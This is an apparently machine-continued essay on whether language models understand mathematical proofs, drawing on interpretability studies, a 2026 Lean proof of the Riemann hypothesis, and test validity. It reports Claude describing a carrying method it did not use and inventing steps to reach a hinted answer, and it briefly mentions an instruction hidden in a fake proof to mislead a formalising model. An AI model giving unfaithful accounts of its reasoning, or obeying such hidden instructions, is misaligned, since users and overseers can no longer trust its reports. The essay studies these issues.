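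Neel Nanda and colleagues removed much of this suspicion by asking whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. With that change, 64 linear probes, one for each square, could recover the board almost perfectly. Both teams also altered the network's internal representation of the board, for instance by turning a disc over, and the network then predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board. This is the strongest evidence, because changing a state that merely happened to match the board would not have affected the predicted moves.

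The network seemed to use its internal board less in the last moves of a game, perhaps because shortcuts work well enough when few squares are empty. Othello has only 64 squares with three possible states each, so success there doesn't show that a model can keep track of something less neatly defined.

*Principled understanding* is the most demanding of the three. A model has it if it replaces many separate facts with a compact procedure that produces them all. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is the other network that Kim cites, a one-layer network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. At first the network memorised every sum in its training set but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100 percent.

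By then the network had learned to turn numbers into angles. If 113 steps make a full circle, turning through 55 steps and then another 71 ends at step 13, so there is no need to subtract 113. To choose an answer to a + b, the network in effect gives each candidate c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where the whole number k, the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. The right answer always scores 1.

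One frequency is not enough. For 55 + 71 with k = 1, the wrong answer 12 scores 0.998, barely less than the correct answer 13, which scores 1. With k = 50, for example, 12 drops to −0.94, but 65 scores 0.998. If we add the two scores, 13 gets 2, while 12 and 65 get less than 0.1 each. However, 22 still gets 1.87, so a clear margin requires more than two frequencies, and this network used five.

The researchers checked their account by disabling parts of the network at different points in training. The circuit for adding angles had formed gradually, while memorised sums were still producing most of the answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped when a training rule that penalises large weights removed what the network had memorised. An examiner who saw only the answers would therefore have dated the breakthrough too late.

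So the network found a general method, but it is less clear that having this method amounts to understanding modular addition. The network can't explain why angles help, or use them to work out which day of the week it will be in 100 days. It has the most demanding kind of understanding on Beckmann and Queloz's list, but hardly any of the abilities on Avigad's.

### Many narrow rules

A network trained on one kind of sum, under pressure to keep its weights small, is an especially favourable case. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four general-purpose models do ordinary arithmetic, using short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" that the models answered correctly. They replaced one component's activity at a time with its activity on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the answer shifted.

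In Llama 3 8B, the components they identified in this way accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance. In each of the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons, 1.5 percent of the layer's neurons, were enough. Most of these neurons follow narrow rules. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and makes the numbers in that range more likely as answers. Since 226 − 68 is 158, this neuron makes the right answer slightly more likely, and neurons with other rules make it more likely still. For each of the four operations, the researchers matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons to such a rule. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums.

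Narrow rules can combine into a sound method, even if that seems like a poor way to understand addition. Suppose that one group of neurons always narrows a sum down to ten consecutive numbers and another always finds its last digit. Together they will always give the right answer, because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one with each last digit. But nothing guarantees that both groups always succeed, so a model that relies on such rules may have a gap that nobody notices until someone asks for a sum it gets wrong. A pupil who learns to carry, by contrast, can see why the method works for any two numbers.

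Beckmann and Queloz call the result a "motley mix" and compare a model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members differ wildly in expertise. Memorised text, shortcuts and general procedures all contribute at once, and a good procedure can be outweighed by the rest. In logic, for example, researchers found a circuit that correctly handles the form of a simple argument, but mechanisms that respond to how plausible the premises sound can overwhelm it. A model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument if it has an implausible premise, such as that apples are a kind of institution.

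Beckmann and Queloz infer from this that even broad success can't reveal whether a model relies on unifying principles or on many shortcuts. This is a serious problem for behavioural tests, though the apple example suggests a partial remedy. An examiner who suspects that a model judges arguments by plausibility can write valid arguments with silly premises and check whether the model still judges them valid, but it is harder to test for shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

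Two 2026 papers found some order in how models reason. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* traced sums such as 143 + 81 through a network module by module and found a division of tasks that models weak at arithmetic lacked. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* examined logic problems about what follows from given facts and rules. The more layers a network had, the more accurately a simple probe could identify from its activity which intermediate statements were provable. This is consistent with forward chaining, which starts from the facts and repeatedly adds whatever follows from them.

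*Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) is closer to proofs. It grouped patterns of activity in models as they wrote out solutions to mathematical problems, and found that the groups matched approaches better than topics. Two other language models labelled the approaches, which is a weakness, though the study compared their labels with matched controls. If the result holds up, a model's activity when it writes the norm proof may have more in common with its activity on other arguments that bring in a larger number system than with its activity on other facts about squares. A good answer to the transfer question in the exam on the norm proof relies on that sort of connection. But all three studies are about solving problems, and a model could explain a solution differently from how it reached it.

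### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such a case. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 36 + 59 without writing out any steps. Two computations ran in parallel. One estimated the sum as near 92 by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60. The other used only the last digits, applying what was in effect a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Claude answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

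The researchers then asked Claude to say briefly how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This is the method schools teach, but the researchers found no sign that Claude had used it. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do them internally without examples to copy, so nothing in training forced its explanations to match its method.

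The model also used the hidden method outside arithmetic exercises. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active when the model predicted a year in a list of scientific references. The first volume of the journal *Polymer* dates from 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of volume 36, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. By Beckmann and Queloz's standard this is rather impressive, because one internal state connects an arithmetic exercise with a date in a bibliography.

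Mistakes could show an examiner which method was used, as they do with the child who thinks that 8 + 6 is 13, but right answers alone could not. If Claude's estimate of the size were too high by ten, it would answer 105, which a child who forgets to carry would have no reason to answer.

Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and may introduce artefacts of its own. The researchers needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of some tens of words, and an explanation of the norm proof is much longer. The case is strong evidence that a model's account of its own method can be wrong, but it shows little about how often this happens.

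People's accounts of their own reasoning have gaps too. Anthropic points out that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work. A pupil's account of a sum can leave out her neurons and still be true, as long as she went through the steps she mentions. If she worked on paper, or slowly in her head, she can usually tell whether she did, because she paid attention to each step. An adult who just sees that the answer is 95 is less able to tell, and may well describe carrying because that is how she would justify the answer. So people probably do better than Claude did here, but mainly when they work deliberately, as most of us have to when we study a proof.

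Models can also work deliberately, by writing out their steps before they answer. This helps only if the written steps contribute to the answer. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see it compute the square root of 64, an intermediate step it had written down. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led there.

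The mismatch matters less for proofs than it first seems to. Claude's explanation was a good justification of 36 + 59 = 95, and was false only as an account of how Claude got the answer. Someone who explains why norms multiply is talking about norms, and mathematicians who explain a proof rarely describe how they came to believe the theorem. But the case does undermine a teacher's habit of treating a good explanation as a sign of how the student thinks. A pupil who describes carrying correctly very probably adds that way, whereas Claude gave a correct description of carrying but used another method.

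### Keeping track of a proof

Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that even if researchers could read every step of a proof from a model's activity, as they read the Othello board, this would not show that the model understood the proof. By a *world model* they mean an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They don't deny that AI systems could understand things, only that having a world model is enough. Kim makes a related point with a thermostat, which tracks temperature without understanding heat.

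Their first example is a computer made of dominoes, which they take from Douglas Hofstadter. The dominoes spring back up after falling, and their layout tests whether a number is prime. When someone runs it on the number 641, one particular domino never falls. A system that tracked every domino could explain this by saying that none of the neighbouring dominoes fell either, and so on back to the start, but the explanation anyone would want is that 641 is prime.

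For proofs, they use one that Don Zagier published in 1990, in a single sentence. It shows that every prime p that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 is a sum of two squares. Take p = 13 and look for positive whole numbers x, y and z with

x² + 4yz = 13.

The equation x² + 4yz = 13 has three solutions (x, y, z) in positive integers: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Swapping y and z in any solution gives a solution. Three is odd, so the swap can't sort them all into pairs and must leave at least one unchanged. The unchanged solution is (3, 1, 1). Because its y and z are equal, 4yz is the square of 2y, so 13 = 3² + 2².

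For 13 we can simply list the solutions. For a general p, Zagier needed a way to show that their number is odd without listing them, so he introduced a second rule for turning solutions into solutions. The rule sends (x, y, z) to

- (x + 2z, z, y − x − z) if x < y − z,
- (2y − x, y, x − y + z) if y − z < x < 2y,
- (x − 2y, x − y + z, y) if x > 2y.

Applying the rule twice returns the original solution, so it too pairs up the solutions, except any it leaves unchanged. It leaves a solution unchanged only in the middle case and if x = y. The equation then becomes x(x + 4z) = p. Since p is prime, x must be 1, and z must be (p − 1)/4, which is a whole number because p leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. So the rule leaves exactly one solution unchanged, and the total is odd. For p = 13, it leaves (1, 1, 3) unchanged and swaps (1, 3, 1) with (3, 1, 1).

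As with McKay's proof, a reader can check every line and still not know where the three-part rule came from. According to Gupta and Pruthi, a system that only tracked the proof's logical states would be in the same position. It could confirm that the rule leaves exactly one solution unchanged, but it could not identify this as the crucial step, explain why anyone would start from x² + 4yz, or describe the overall strategy. The three abilities it would lack are among those Avigad lists.

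The question about the rule has a good answer, which starts with a square with sides of length x and four y-by-z rectangles attached to it like the sails of a windmill. The whole figure has area x² + 4yz. Most such figures can be cut up in two ways, and Zagier's rule switches from one to the other. For example, a 1-by-1 square with four 3-by-1 sails can have the same outline as a 3-by-3 square with four 1-by-1 sails. Someone who has seen this picture knows why the rule pairs (1, 3, 1) with (3, 1, 1). The objection seems right on this point, because windmills appear nowhere in the proof and a perfect record of its steps would leave them out.

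Gupta and Pruthi consider the reply that the states in a world model could be more abstract, so that "641 is prime" or the strategy of a proof could be a state. They answer that this would make the theory impossible to refute, because its defenders could add another state whenever a world model failed to account for some piece of understanding. The theory would also be circular, because it would explain understanding by putting the understanding into the states.

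This is a fair criticism of a general theory, but it has less force against a claim about a particular network. The network may turn out to have no state for primality, or changing that state may not change its answers. Anthropic's researchers expected to find no planning when they did a similar experiment on Claude, using a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". But before Claude began the second line, its activity represented "rabbit" as a possible ending. When the researchers suppressed that state, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead.

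Researchers experimenting on Zagier's proof could look for a state that represents the goal, an odd number of solutions, while the model is still writing out the three-part rule. If suppressing that state made the model choose a different rule, this would be evidence that the goal had guided the step. But as Gupta and Pruthi argue, the researchers would first need to know what there is to understand in the proof before they could decide which states to look for.

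## The view that proof belongs to a human practice

Mathematicians know what there is to understand in Zagier's proof, including its windmill interpretation. They are still working out what there is to understand in the most famous proof of 2026. Some philosophers think that a proof nobody understands lacks something a proof should have.

### A proof without a paper

The zeta function begins as a sum,

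ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which has a definite total when s is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend the function to every complex number except 1. Euler found that the sum equals a product with one factor for each prime, so facts about ζ carry information about how the primes are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann hypothesis says that all its other zeros have real part ½.

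On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The note came with 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines in all. The proof is correct. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written checkers had accepted it, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

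No paper accompanied the code. Alpöge first put the length of a written version at over 250,000 pages, then said this was a joke, and Landymore gives the real figure as 60,000. Alpöge also admitted that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. Five days later Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a far shorter version, also in code, of about 76,000 lines.

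People started writing explanations almost at once, often with the help of models. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated guide, divides the argument into three parts:

1. Certain weighted sums over the primes up to x stay below about the square root of x, throughout long stretches of the number line that start as late as one likes.
2. This bound could not hold if ζ had a zero with real part greater than ½.
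3. Apart from −2, −4 and so on, the zeros come in pairs, s and 1 − s. A zero with real part 0.3 would need a partner with real part 0.7, which part 2 excludes, so every real part must be ½.

A reader who follows this knows the top level of the proof's plan, in Hamami and Morris's sense, but not why the bound in part 1 holds, which is the hard part. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote a 265-page guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini as an aid to studying the proof. Rubinstein explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the guide derives the hypothesis from a bound of this kind and reduces that bound to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation that also leaves one arithmetic bound underived.

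Other explanations are for different readers. *The Riemann Handbook*, by the GitHub user tamnd, sets out the Lean proof as ordinary mathematics. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) is an interactive introduction for people who know little mathematics, written by the model Fable 5.2 at Dunn's request. On 1 December, Jack Thorne gave a talk on the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in a packed Cambridge lecture theatre (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

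### Insight as part of what a proof is

De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that for most of history, nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. Mathematicians could then pass those ideas on to each other. A proof also gives its reader a reason to believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word, since in principle she can check every step herself.

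De Toffoli and Duede accept that ordinary proofs have gaps, unstated assumptions and often small mistakes. They note that the standard view of such proofs treats formal proof as the ideal, but suggest that the large number of formal proofs from AI may lead mathematicians to look for a different ideal. The article's introduction describes their proposal as a new definition, on which a proof must be shareable and intelligible and, above all, must give people insight.

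The complaint is that the code for the Riemann hypothesis came before people had the ideas, rather than about length or Lean. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, but it follows an exposition that mathematicians published in 1995, as Xena's *FLT* (2026) points out, so people had the ideas three decades before they had the code.

Being able to check a proof alone is also different from gaining insight from it, as the Riemann hypothesis illustrates. Reading Alpöge's archive at a line a minute for eight hours a day would take 97 years, while Sernau's version would take 158 days. One persistent person could therefore check the shorter proof if she also read the parts of Lean's library that it uses, but she might end up as dissatisfied as the readers Poincaré described.

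Insight is a demanding requirement, and some accepted proofs by people don't meet it. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, discuss the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages by many authors. No one person can take in the whole proof, and even mathematicians who worked on it think it contains many errors, all small enough to fix. They also mention that a sudoku needs at least 17 clues to have a unique solution. A computer established this by searching the cases with 16 clues, and the search doesn't explain why the minimum is 17. When a computer helped to prove the four colour theorem in the 1970s, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician had seen a proof of it, but mathematicians have largely accepted the theorem as proved.

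The proposal is therefore too narrow as a definition of "proof" as mathematicians use the word, but more plausible as a claim about what they want from proofs. Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to serve its purpose for mathematicians. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, writes that the real innovation in his most original preprint was the language that made its theorem possible, especially two definitions, and that this language ended up in a 700-page book. Collas (2026) calls theorems and papers the countable residue of mathematics, and thinks that machines are good at producing them but take no part in the process that builds a shared understanding.

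Not every mathematician has these priorities. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) cares most that mathematics is consistent and reliable enough to support science and civilisation. Someone who shares that concern has little reason to call the proof of the Riemann hypothesis empty.

The view also has trouble justifying the word "human". Suppose that several models proved theorems, explained the ideas to each other, corrected each other's misunderstandings and used what they had learned in later proofs. If proof requires shared insight, De Toffoli and Duede would need a reason to deny that these models had it. They could say that the models only appear to understand, but the claim that proof belongs to a human practice doesn't show this, so they would need a separate argument, such as Searle's.

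### Plus and quus

Tanswell and Berg draw on Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein for a reason to keep models out of the practice, or at least not to trust them as members. Let n be larger than any total anyone has ever computed, and define a new operation, *quus*, so that x quus y is x + y if the total is no more than n, and 5 otherwise. Every sum anyone has ever done is then a correct example of both quus and plus. Kripke asked what makes it true that someone who has done all those sums meant plus rather than quus.

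Tanswell and Berg turn this into a question about evidence. A model learns from a finite number of examples, which always fit more than one general pattern. However well it has added so far, it might have learned quus instead of plus, and the next sum might be the first to reveal this. The same goes for definitions and rules of inference. The difference could also appear with small numbers. A model might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on line 1389 of a proof, where it treats it as 5.

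They don't claim that the model follows a strange rule, or any rule. If a random number generator happens to print 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, the output agrees with "add 2", but that is no reason to expect 16 next. They conclude that a model's good record can give us only probabilistic grounds for trusting its next proof. They compare such a record to the Miller–Rabin test, which can establish that a number is prime with as high a probability as anyone wants but never proves it.

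One could object that pupils also learn to add from a finite number of examples. Tanswell and Berg reply that people have similar biology and culture, and that long experience shows such deviance to be rare among them and easy to correct. They argue that models are more like an alien intelligence and already behave in ways we can't predict.

Shared biology helps, but less than this suggests. Because pupils' brains are alike, a teacher can use her experience with thousands of earlier pupils to predict how a new one will go on. But that experience can't show that people would give the right answer beyond n, because by definition nobody has done sums that large. If all human brains switched to quus at that point, we would agree with each other and never notice.

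Shared training doesn't clearly separate people from models either, since models learn from textbooks and papers that people wrote, though they miss lessons in which a teacher watches a child count cups. Correction makes a larger practical difference. A pupil who is told that 1 isn't prime will usually remember it next week, but telling a chatbot the same thing doesn't usually change its weights, so the next user may get the same mistake. Post-training, however, can correct a model on a scale that no school could match, and when Lean checks the proofs, the correction is also stricter than any teacher's.

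Tanswell and Berg insist that theirs is not a general sceptical argument, because they have particular evidence that models go wrong. They mention early models that could prove that √2 is irrational but often failed with √3, and an older one that could not reliably calculate with numbers of more than three digits. But they also say that their conclusion would hold however reliable models became, and these claims are hard to reconcile. If the bare possibility of quus is enough reason to distrust a model, it is also enough reason for mathematicians to distrust each other. If the argument depends on evidence of actual strange behaviour, it gets weaker as that behaviour disappears, and they acknowledge that newer models do much better.

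A more modest version of the view is still defensible. We can infer less from a model's run of right answers than from a pupil's, because we know less about how the model will handle new cases. Nikankin and colleagues found narrow rules in models' arithmetic, which makes this a practical worry. The worry doesn't apply to the network that adds modulo 113, because an examiner can try all 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums, but most of mathematics can't be tested exhaustively.

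### Checking a proof that a model wrote

Someone who doesn't trust a model can still read its proof, but Tanswell and Berg argue that this is harder than reading a colleague's. They borrow an image from the writer Cory Doctorow. A chess grandmaster who prepares with a computer but plays her own matches is a *centaur*, with a human head and a powerful body. A driver who supervises an autopilot, ready to take over if something goes wrong, is part of a *reverse centaur*. People are bad at the driver's job because it requires constant attention to something that is usually fine. So as models make fewer mistakes, the remaining ones may become harder for readers to catch.

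Mathematicians' reading habits add to the difficulty. Some studies suggest that referees focus more on a proof's overall idea, and on whether its tools suit the problem, than on checking every line, although some eye-tracking studies suggest the opposite. Reading this way works if the author is competent and writes in good faith, because such authors rarely make mistakes in routine passages. A model might make mistakes in any passage, and its prose will sound just as authoritative when it does.

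OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45 percent of them with Lean code. Three of the others have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). As Tanswell and Berg would predict, a reader who is looking for the main idea can easily miss a wrong sign. But mathematicians have always made sign errors, so the three papers don't show that models make kinds of mistakes that referees have never learned to look for.

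If reading is unreliable, a proof assistant could do the checking. Tanswell and Berg consider *autoformalisation*, in which a model translates an informal proof into a language such as Lean's and the proof assistant checks the translation. If Lean rejects the result, the original proof may still be correct and the translation wrong. If Lean accepts it, the model may have made the theorem trivial or added an assumption. They also imagine a cheat who hides an instruction in a fake proof, telling the model to formalise an easier result. Somebody would then have to check the translation by hand, which makes that person part of a reverse centaur again.

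These are good reasons not to treat Lean's check of a translation as a check of the original. They matter much less for the Riemann hypothesis. If Claude garbled an informal argument while translating it into Lean, and the garbled version passed, the garbled version is a proof. Claude's concept of addition doesn't matter either, because Lean's library defines addition and the checker would reject any step that relied on quus instead. A program can also list every assumption a proof depends on, and Rubinstein reports that this one uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

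The checker might have bugs, and people found some in Lean's core in 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes the checker he wrote in response, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. This checker also accepted Alpöge's proof. Tanswell and Berg could still say that trusting a computer is not mathematical justification in the full sense, but anyone who accepts the four colour theorem has already given up that standard.

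### What a person still has to read

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement matches what mathematicians meant. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

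The formal Riemann hypothesis needs similar care. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through it clause by clause. Without the clause that sets aside −2, −4 and so on, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and −2 does not have real part ½. Another clause excludes s = 1, where ζ has no value. Functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Lean's ζ has an arbitrary one there, about −0.977. If that value were 0, the statement without that clause would be trivially false.

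All this amounts to about twenty lines, including the more general theorems that Alpöge also proved, and experts had vetted the definition of the hypothesis before he used it. Other theorems require many more lines. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's main library. Xena also found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For one paper, on a conjecture open since 1960, the code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did.

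Lean also doesn't check explanations. A model's English explanation of why the bound on the prime sums holds could be entirely wrong while the theorem is true and the code correct. Tanswell and Berg's argument about tired readers therefore still applies fully to a model's explanation of a formal proof, even where it no longer gives reason to doubt the theorem.

### What readers learn from a model

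Tanswell and Berg conclude that leaving the creation of proofs to models undermines justification and understanding. Many mathematicians are less pessimistic, some because models have helped them understand things. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a complaint that most of the OpenAI papers were hard to read, even for experts, but also mentions that one reader asked Claude for a better-written version of one of them and got it. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, uses AI to check his own papers in Lean and says that this improves his research. He directs the AI in a "centaur" arrangement, which Tanswell and Berg also find promising.

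In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call AI remarkably good at proving theorems but warn that formalising everything in a hurry would probably do lasting damage. On Avigad's account, understanding is a set of abilities, so a model that explains a proof and a person who learns from the explanation can both understand the proof.

It helps to ask separately whether the result is justified, whether readers come to understand it, and whether the model does. For the Riemann hypothesis, the result is justified, and readers understand part of the argument, probably more each week. Neither fact settles whether Claude understands the proof. The checkers would accept the same code if someone had found it by chance, and readers can learn from a textbook, which understands nothing. De Toffoli and Duede's complaint is mainly about readers, so a good enough explanation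 from a person or a model would answer it.

An examiner can at least measure a reader's understanding. She could give number theorists a model's account of the bound and then ask them questions like those in the exam on the norm proof, such as where the argument uses each hypothesis, or whether the method would work for another function. These questions would be much more useful than asking whether the account felt illuminating, because a fluent but wrong explanation can feel illuminating too. Good answers would show that the account conveyed understanding, though they might depend partly on what the number theorists already knew.

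What readers learn from a model's explanation might also be evidence about the model. When a student learns the norm proof from a textbook, the author understood it before she did. If a model explained the bound before any person had worked out why it holds, no human author would have understood it first. Someone who denied that the model understood the bound would have to explain how readers came to understand it from a text written without that understanding.

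The understanding could come entirely from the readers. Geologists learn from cliffs, and Hamami and Morris think readers can find a plan in a proof whose author never had one. But a model, unlike a cliff, can answer questions. If number theorists kept telling the model where they were stuck, and it kept producing the reason they were missing, it would be harder to give the number theorists all the credit.

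## Whether tests made for people are valid for models

A teacher can rely on the seven-question exam on the norm proof because she knows what mistakes students make. If models make different mistakes, seven right answers may support a much weaker conclusion about a model.

### From a score to a conclusion

The *construct validity* of a test is the degree to which it measures what its users say it measures. A construct is something nobody can measure directly, such as extraversion or comprehension of a proof. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies their two main criteria to models. Scores on different tests of the same construct should correlate with each other, and they should correlate less with scores on tests of something else. For example, scores on a good test of proof comprehension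 should correlate strongly with scores on an oral exam about the same proof and only weakly with scores on a spelling test.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. Only 53.4 percent of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Human exams and other existing sources supplied questions for 38.2 percent of the benchmarks, and 32.4 percent of the articles compared models with people. Exams written for people can miss what models find hard. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, and a model's score is a poor guide to how it handles awkward ones. Examiners also see no need to ask a person the same question in several wordings,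 but a small change of wording can change a model's answer.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to using human tests on models at all, unless somebody first shows that the tests work the same way there. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but if it displays 0, nobody concludes that the robot is dead. Their condition for carrying a test over is *measurement invariance*. Write ξ for how much of the construct somebody has, and Xᵢ for their score on question i. A common model of a test is

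Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ,

where αᵢ is the score to expect when ξ is 0, λᵢ is how strongly the score depends on ξ, and εᵢ is noise. Test designers estimate the α's and λ's from many people's answers. The test is invariant if people and models with the same ξ have the same distribution of scores.

The exam on the norm proof could fail this condition. Undergraduates who state the main idea well tend to do well on the other questions, so the question about the main idea has a large λ for them. A model trained on many explanations of the proof might state the main idea well even if it understood little of the rest. The question would then have a high α and a λ near zero for models, and the teacher could learn almost nothing about a model from an answer that would give her a lot of information about a student.

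*Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) found similarly weak links between questions. Models answered visual physics problems and five simpler subtests of the perception and knowledge the problems seemed to require. When a model passed all the subtests, its accuracy on the main problem was barely higher, and sometimes lower.

Someone who holds Avigad's view could reply that the exam doesn't have to measure a hidden quantity, because the questions sample the abilities themselves. That is fair, but seven questions are a tiny sample, and inferring the other abilities from them still depends on how the answer to one question is related to the answer to another.

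### Keystones and potemkins

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) state precisely what an examiner assumes when she relies on a few questions. X is the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as the haiku. An *interpretation* of the concept is a function f that labels each string in X as a valid use of the concept (1) or not (0). One interpretation, f\*, is correct. The human set, F_h, contains every interpretation that people have, including f\*, and the model set, F_l, contains every interpretation that models have.

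People misunderstand haikus in only a few of the countless possible ways, and their mistakes have a pattern. Someone who thinks the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two examples are enough to expose the mistake.

A *keystone set* S is a minimal set of strings such that the only interpretation in F_h that agrees with f\* on all of S is f\* itself. So a person who gets the whole keystone set right must understand the concept. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it gets a keystone set right but its interpretation is not f\*, and each string it gets wrong is a *potemkin*. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were supposedly just façades.

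### An exam on induction with four questions

A proof by induction shows that a statement holds for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on by proving it for 1 and then proving that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. Suppose an exam consists of four arguments, and the candidate has to say whether each is a valid proof by induction.

- A: 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2. This is true for n = 1, and adding n + 1 to both sides turns the formula for n into the formula for n + 1.
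- B: 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 + 7. Adding n + 1 to both sides turns the formula for n into the formula for n + 1.
- C: n² − n + 41 is always prime. This is true for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40.
- D: 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1) = n². This is true for n = 1, and adding 2n + 1 to both sides turns the formula for n into the formula for n + 1.

A and D are valid. B has a correct inductive step but no base case, and its formula is false for every n. C checks forty cases without an inductive step, and its claim fails at n = 41, where the value is 41².

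Suppose, for simplicity, that people misunderstand induction in only three ways. Some think that only the inductive step matters, and some think that checking the first several cases is enough. Others think that the inductive step is circular because it assumes the statement for n, so they reject every proof by induction. The last row of the table shows a stranger mistake, discussed below.

| Interpretation | A | B | C | D |
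|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | valid | invalid | invalid | valid |
| Only the step matters | valid | valid | invalid | valid |
| Checking cases is enough | valid | invalid | valid | valid |
| The step is circular | invalid | invalid | invalid | invalid |
| Induction fails for odd numbers | valid | invalid | invalid | invalid |

Only B exposes the belief that the step is all that matters, and only C exposes the belief in checking cases. Either A or D exposes the belief that induction is circular. A keystone set therefore consists of three questions, B, C and either A or D.

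Suppose a model judges inductive proofs perfectly, except that it rejects every one about odd numbers. No student who got A, B and C right would make this mistake. But the model passes the keystone set A, B and C and still gets D wrong, so D is a potemkin. The other keystone set would have caught this model, but it would have missed a model whose only exception was A.

If X has N strings and the keystone set has k of them, then 2^(N − k) interpretations agree with f\* on the keystone set, and all but one are wrong. With a hundred strings and a keystone set of three, that is about 1.6 × 10²⁹ interpretations. An examiner testing people can ignore the wrong ones because nobody has them, but she needs some other reason to ignore them when testing a model.

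### When a keystone set works for models

Mancoridis and colleagues' main theoretical result is that keystone sets are a valid test for models if F_l = F_h. This is true, but it is enough that F_l lies within F_h, so that every mistake models make is also one that people make. If a model then passes the keystone set S, its interpretation is in F_h and agrees with f\* on S, so by the definition of a keystone set it is f\*. Models don't also have to make every mistake people make, such as thinking that induction is circular.

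Even this condition is stronger than necessary. A keystone set is valid for models exactly when no wrong interpretation in F_l agrees with f\* on the whole set. Models may therefore have misunderstandings that no person has, as long as the questions expose them. For example, a model that rejected every proof with a plus sign in it would fail on A. According to the paper's abstract, human benchmarks are valid for models *only* if models misunderstand concepts as people do, which is a stronger claim than the result supports. A single potemkin does show that a keystone set is not a valid test for models in general, so the corollary is correct.

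The paper defines F_l as the interpretations of any possible language model. Under that definition almost no test could be valid, since a developer could deliberately train a model to make an exception for odd numbers. An examiner should care more about the models people use and how often they make strange mistakes.

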